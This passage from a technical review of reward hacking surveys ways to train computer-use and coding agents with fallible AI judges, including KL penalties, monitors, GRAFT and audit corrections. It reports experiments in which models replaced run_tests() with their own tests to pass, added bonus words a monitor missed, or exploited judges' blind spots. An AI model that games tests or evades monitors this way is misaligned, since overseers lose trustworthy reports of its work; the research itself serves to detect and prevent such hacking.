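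The result is weak evidence that the verdicts work as a reward, because the training method also has the agent imitate the recommended actions. The improvement also led to completed tasks only when the corrected action had been the last obstacle. Sahu and Pandey warn that repeated runs of the same training vary widely. With variation like theirs, a single-run improvement of the size researchers usually publish would point in the wrong direction about a third of the time.

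LiteGUI can't inspect the machine during training, because it never executes the policy's actions. Its judge could still use the rules for evidence by accepting each tick only after finding a screenshot, taken after the relevant action, that shows the result.

### Retraining the judge to catch false successes

Another option is to retrain the judge on the errors it makes most often. Computer-use judges err most often on *false successes*, which are failed attempts that look finished or that the agent claims to have finished. Sun and colleagues trained two open models, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, to recognise them.

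Training required far more labels than people could provide, so several strong judges graded each attempt. A majority vote would have helped little, because strong judges tend to make the same mistakes. In tests, a vote among the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. The training set therefore includes only attempts on which the verdicts were nearly unanimous, which left about 97,000 samples, each with a judge's written reasoning. This filter removes attempts on which the judges disagree, but a failed attempt that all the judges accept stays in the data labelled as a success.

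Sun and colleagues train the model in two stages. It first learns to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts. After this stage, it can recognise many false successes on some tries but not others. In the second stage, they collect those cases and train the model on them with GRPO.

The table shows the results on OSReward, in percent.

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted, hard subset | Successes rejected, hard subset |
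|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 40.1 | 1.1 | 85.9 | 2.3 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0 | 13.4 | 42.4 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 25.5 | 7.6 | 63.1 | 16.3 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 13.8 | 15.0 | 39.9 | 31.4 |

Training made both models much stricter. It also made them somewhat better at telling successes from failures, because the drop in accepted failures was larger than the rise in rejected successes. The effect carried over to three other benchmarks. The published results don't separate the two stages, so it is unclear how much the GRPO stage contributed.

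Sun and colleagues put the cost of the 51,200 grades at about $68 with the 9B model, compared with $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

Even OS-Shepherd-9B would reward mostly failures when the policy is weak. With 60 successes in 1,000 attempts, as in the earlier example, the original 9B model would accept about 59 successes and 377 failures, while OS-Shepherd-9B would accept about 52 successes and 132 failures. Failures would make up 72% of rewarded attempts, down from 86%.

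Sun and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd only on recorded attempts, so it is unknown how well it would resist a policy trained against it. Caution is warranted because policies hacked the judges that Liu and colleagues compared, despite those judges' high agreement on fixed data.

### Searching for answers the judge misgrades

OS-Shepherd learns from mistakes found in existing attempts. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) instead introduces REFORM, which uses the reward model to guide a search for new mistakes. REFORM works on scalar reward models for chat answers.

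To find false positives, they start with a language model trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step, they take the k most likely next tokens and choose the token y that maximises

r(x, text so far + y) + α log π⁻(y | x, text so far),

where x is the user's request, r is the reward model's score, π⁻ is the model that writes bad answers, and α is a weight. The first term pushes the answer towards a high reward, and the second keeps it readable. The result should be a bad answer that the reward model likes. A similar search starts with a model that writes good answers and looks for ones that the reward model scores too low.

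Pathmanathan and Huang keep a bad answer if the reward model scores it higher than the good answer to the same request. They add the pair to the training data with the correct ranking, then retrain the reward model from scratch. To limit computation, they search from only 5% of the original pairs, about 2,100 in one dataset and 3,800 in the other.

They then tested the reward models on answers that another language model had altered by padding them or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than ordinary reward models. However, the search was clearly better than simpler methods only at finding good answers with low scores. Changing the text at random, or using prompts based on known weaknesses, also found bad answers with high scores, which are the more dangerous error in reinforcement learning.

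Pathmanathan and Huang trained policies with the new reward model, using PPO among other methods, and the policies' answers remained as readable, varied and useful as before. The repair therefore did no obvious harm, but these results don't show whether it delays hacking. Testing that would require tracking a trustworthy score throughout a long run. One round of repairs may also not last, since Lyu and colleagues' policies soon found another pattern to exploit when the first was blocked.

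A trainer could adapt the search to LiteGUI by replacing the model that writes bad answers with the distilled policy, so that the search favours flaws the policy is likely to produce. People would then have to check which of the highly scored plans were bad. The judge's five scores are too coarse to guide a choice between individual tokens, because most candidates would tie. But the judge runs locally, so the trainer can read the probability of each score and use the probability-weighted average, as Liu and colleagues did with their ten-point scale.

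## Changing the training so that judge errors are reinforced less

If a judge still makes mistakes after every practical fix, a trainer can change how training uses its scores. Gates do part of this by withholding the judge's reward from failed work. Other methods change the update itself, and most of them leave the judge unchanged.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The standard restraint is a KL penalty. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, called the reference, and maximises

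J(π) = average reward of π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from it.

If the policy could take any form, this objective would be highest when each output y had a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where R(y) is the output's reward. An output that the reference almost never writes needs a very high reward to become common. The penalty is therefore most useful against bizarre outputs, such as strings of punctuation, and least useful against flaws the policy already produces, such as false ticks.

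Suppose LiteGUI's judge gives a plan with a false tick 1.0 when it deserves 0.5. At a weight of 0.30, the mistake adds 0.15 to the reward. With β = 0.04, Hi-Agent's value, that multiplies the plan's odds against an honest 0.5 plan by exp(0.15/0.04), or about 43. With β = 0.5, the factor is only 1.35. But a correct click earns just 0.20 more than a distant one, and at β = 0.5 this multiplies its odds by only 1.49, down from 148. The penalty weakens the useful feedback along with the errors. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the real factors would differ.)

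Moya and colleagues derive bounds for training with a KL penalty of coefficient β and a judge that only accepts or rejects. If the policy starts at the reference and the judge initially accepts a share a₀ of its outputs, the KL divergence is at most (1 − a₀)/β throughout exact gradient ascent. The share of hacks, meaning bad outputs that the judge accepts, can change by at most √(KL/2).

With a₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.04, this limit is 250 percentage points, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 100 points. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 points would require β = 25. The penalty restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so the same bound applies to correct outputs, and their probability couldn't rise by more than 10 points either.

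LiteGUI is one of several recent recipes that set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0. This avoids running a reference model on every output and lets the policy move further from its starting point. It is reasonable when the reward is a reliable test, but less so when 30% of the reward's weight is on a judge that accepts some bad plans.

*Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a different restraint, which steers updates towards regions where the reward is more accurate. It links a reward model's accuracy to the flatness of the optimum, or how little the reward changes when the policy's parameters change slightly. Moya and colleagues point out that flatness alone doesn't show that the reward is correct, since a judge that accepts everything gives a perfectly flat reward. In their simulation with a small neural policy, hacks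 still increased with this method, though they acknowledge that it has helped on particular tasks.

### When to stop

Stopping training early also limits drift. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on their gold scores as stopping sooner. Early stopping requires no reference model, but the trainer has to know when to stop.

The judge's scores can't determine when to stop training. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record can be the same whether or not some accepted outputs are hacks. Any stopping rule that uses only the record must therefore stop training at the same step in both cases, even if training should continue in one and stop in the other.

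Stopping after a fixed number of steps is no more dependable. *Steering RL Training*, a project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, trained a small model on programming problems with a loophole in the tests. Without a safeguard, hacking became dominant after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps. A trainer who had seen those runs could stop the next one at step 70, but a different model or learning rate would probably need a different limit. LiteGUI trains for a single pass through the data, which also limits drift but doesn't test whether the plans are still improving.

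The remaining option is to run a gold check at intervals and keep the best checkpoint, but this selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 15%, and each is tested on 200 tasks. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 19%. The trainer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on fresh tasks.

### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

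A trainer who knows what a hack looks like can build a *monitor*, a separate check that flags suspicious attempts. The trainer can then subtract a penalty from each flagged attempt's reward or exclude the attempt from the update (*screening*).

*Steering RL Training* compares the two on Qwen3-4B, using medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt mentioned that run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real tests. A hack was a solution that passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

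Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. After ordinary GRPO, it hacked 79% of the time on new problems, and another 14% of the time it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. The researchers did three training runs for each safeguard and set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution.

With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

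Penalising hacks worked better than screening them out, because discarding a hack doesn't make related behaviour less likely. Under screening, solutions that were correct but also replaced the tests still earned full reward, so replacing the tests became more common and some full hacks reappeared. A penalty usually puts a hack's reward below its group's average, and GRPO then lowers the probability of everything in that output, including the replacement tests.

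The researchers also tried imperfect monitors, including a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to answer 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. Haiku was 67% accurate on held-out examples but only about 50% accurate during training, although it caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks. Using it as a penalty gave some protection, but with screening, hacking took over in two of the three runs.

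Accuracy alone didn't predict which monitor would work. The probe was about 80% accurate during the penalty runs, and none of those runs ended in hacking. A monitor made by randomly flipping 10% of the correct labels was more accurate, but hacking took over in one of its three penalty runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of hacking. For a penalty, catching most hacks may matter more than avoiding false alarms, though three runs per setting are too few to be sure.

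False alarms still hurt performance. Across all the runs, monitor accuracy correlated with programming performance, at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. Penalising an honest solution discourages good code, whereas screening it out only loses the example. At the same monitor strength, performance was 2.3 points higher with screening than with penalties.

Each method also failed in its own way. In one screening run, the monitor discarded more than half of the outputs, so the few hacks it missed dominated the remaining batch. Penalties can fail because they are too small. If the penalty equals the reward and the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack still earns 10% of the full reward on average, while an ordinary wrong answer earns nothing (ignoring false alarms). Doubling the penalty would lower that average to −80%.

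More generally, a penalty makes the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so training can teach the policy bad behaviour that the monitor misses.

For LiteGUI, a monitor could flag plans with ticks that the screenshots don't support. It would have to catch false ticks that the judge accepts, so asking the same Qwen model the same question again would add little. A narrower question, such as which screenshot shows the new folder, might work better, but nobody has tested this.

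### Confining hacks to parameters that can be removed

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, introduce GRAFT, which uses a monitor without changing the reward. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons to each layer, the *retain adapter* and the *forget adapter*. Both are active while the policy writes its outputs. Training then works as follows:

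- An unflagged attempt updates both adapters.
- A flagged attempt updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
- Some extra training uses the retain adapter alone, usually on tasks without the loophole, so that it learns to work by itself.

After training, they delete the forget adapter. Flagged hacks keep their full reward, so the policy gains nothing by evading the monitor.

GRAFT also leaves flagged attempts out of the group's mean. In the four-plan example from the start, plan D's undeserved grade of 0.9 reduced plan B's advantage to zero. If a monitor flagged D, the mean of the other three would be 0.63, so B's reward of 0.7 would be about 0.07 above it. GRAFT still divides by the standard deviation of all four rewards, about 0.24, which makes B's advantage +0.27.

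The main reinforcement-learning experiment used Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle. The model had to write both a solution and the function that tested it, and it could cheat in three ways. The monitor caught only one of them, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes.

Before the forget adapter was deleted, the policy cheated in this way on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero. On a version where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training. A model trained with a reward penalty instead still cheated on about 26% of attempts in a way the monitor missed. A model trained with both adapters but no routing of flagged attempts cheated on about 22%, so deleting an adapter was not enough by itself.

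However, the undetected kinds of cheating never became common during GRAFT training on this puzzle, so the deletion had little to remove. Ward and colleagues think this is because the policy was already earning full reward from the detectable kind and gained little by trying others.

The six toy environments, which used a model with 135 million parameters, are a better test of undetected hacks. In one, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned a bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flagged every word except "indeed". In some environments, the policy kept producing undetected hacks throughout training, but deleting the forget adapter reduced these too, presumably because the adapter had learned something general about earning the bonus. Across the six environments, GRAFT left less hacking than any other method tested, but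 the model often did worse on the intended task than it did with penalties.

These results are compatible with those in *Steering RL Training*, where penalties mostly worked, because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail. They gave each monitor a consistent blind spot that the policy could learn. A judge that repeatedly accepts false ticks also has such a blind spot, unlike randomly flipped labels. The case for GRAFT is therefore stronger if the monitor is likely to share the judge's weakness.

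GRAFT can fail if the policy produces only hacks, because there is no good behaviour to reinforce. The forget adapter can also absorb useful skills, which are lost when it is removed. Without the extra training of the retain adapter, task performance fell to almost zero in two toy environments, but the extra training made no significant difference on the number puzzle.

All of the reinforcement-learning tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single response, and simple rule-based monitors rather than language models. Ward and colleagues also applied a version of GRAFT to a 32-billion-parameter programming agent, but they trained it to imitate recorded attempts. When the prompt told it to hack, the trained agent did so on none of 99 test tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained model, even though the labels covered only 20% of the hacks in the training data.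 This was one training run, and it doesn't show how GRAFT would behave when a multi-step agent generates its own training data.

### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues propose a method that needs no description of the hacks. A trusted person or test checks some of the outputs that the judge accepted and labels each one correct or incorrect. The trainer uses these labels to estimate h, the direction in parameter space that increases the frequency of hacks fastest. Moving the parameters directly against h might also make correct outputs less common, because hacks and correct outputs often share features.

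They therefore first remove the part of h that lies along g, the direction in which ordinary training raises the judge's acceptance rate. The corrected update is

g − λ[h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g],

where λ sets the strength of the correction. To first order, this raises acceptance exactly as fast as before. If the judge accepts every correct output, accepted outputs are either correct or hacks, so any reduction the correction makes in hacks becomes an equal increase in correct outputs.

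For a model with two parameters, let g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary training raises acceptance at a rate of 1, of which 0.6 comes from hacks and 0.4 from correct outputs. With λ = 1, the corrected update is (1, −0.8). Acceptance still rises at a rate of 1, but hacks now fall at a rate of 0.04 and correct outputs rise at a rate of 1.04. If λ were below about 0.94, hacks would still increase, but more slowly than under ordinary training.

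They tested the method in simulated one-step decision problems and on the small language model from their digit-replacement task. After training with ordinary GRPO, 2.2% of the model's answers had been correct. With the new method, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

When auditors check only some of the agent's runs, the trainer must give extra weight to each hack they find, to account for hacks in the runs they didn't check. If each run has a one in four chance of being audited, the trainer counts each hack found four times. The updates then go in the right direction on average, but the estimate becomes noisier as audits become rarer, and a single update can go the wrong way.

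Auditing a quarter would also take a lot of labels at LiteGUI's scale. If the judge accepted half of the 1.1 million plans, a quarter of those would be about 137,000 plans, which would take about 4,600 hours to audit at two minutes each. Auditing 1% would take about 180 hours, but each hack found would count a hundred times, and nobody has shown that the correction works with so few labels. LiteGUI's judge also rejects some good plans and gives graded scores, and the theory doesn't allow for either.

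### Refreshing the judge as the policy changes

A trainer can keep training the reward model on the policy's latest attempts instead of correcting each update. *WebRL* (2024) trains web agents in phases and turns failed attempts from one phase into new tasks for the next. A learned reward model judges whether each attempt succeeded. According to Hu and colleagues, WebRL trains this model on the policy's own trajectories so that it learns from the kinds of attempts it will grade. They say this reduces the mismatch that a policy can exploit, but they still consider robustness under long training an open problem.

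Retraining the judge on new attempts helps only if their labels are reliable. If the judge accepts a false tick and is then trained on that verdict, the update reinforces the mistake. For example, retraining the image-generation judge described earlier on its own labels helped only briefly. Fresh labels from people or scripts avoid this problem, but the policy may be exploiting a different flaw by the time the new judge is ready.

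Refreshing the judge also changes what a given reward means. A plan that scored 0.8 in one phase might score 0.5 in the next, so the trainer can't compare average rewards across phases without re-grading a fixed set of plans. WebRL also uses a KL constraint and filters the past attempts it reuses, so its results alone wouldn't show how much the refreshed judge contributed.

### Labels, computation and knowledge of the hacks

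| Method | Trusted labels | Extra computation | Knowledge of the hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | None | A reference model run on every output | None |
| Early stopping | A gold check at each candidate stopping point | The test runs | None |
| Penalty or screening | Enough to build and test the monitor | The monitor run on every attempt | What the monitor should flag |
| GRAFT | Enough to build and test the monitor | The monitor, two adapters and extra training | At least one form that the monitor can detect |
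| Audit correction | Audits of accepted outputs throughout training | One more gradient per update | None, if auditors can recognise correct work |
| Refreshed judge | New labels in each phase | Repeated training of the judge | None, if the labels are reliable |

Monitoring can take less compute than the rest of training. In *Steering RL Training*, a run without the probe took about 12 GPU-hours and a run with it took about 17.5, at a cost of roughly $60. The researchers expected a more efficient implementation to reduce the difference.

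The methods that need no labels during training also can't distinguish a good plan from a convincing bad one. For LiteGUI, a false tick is a flaw that a trainer can describe in advance, so a penalty would take little work to try first. GRAFT would be an alternative if the policy learned to get past the monitor. Human labels are more useful for flaws that nobody has thought of, and a trainer with only a few hundred would probably do better to use them to decide when to stop training than to correct a million noisy updates.
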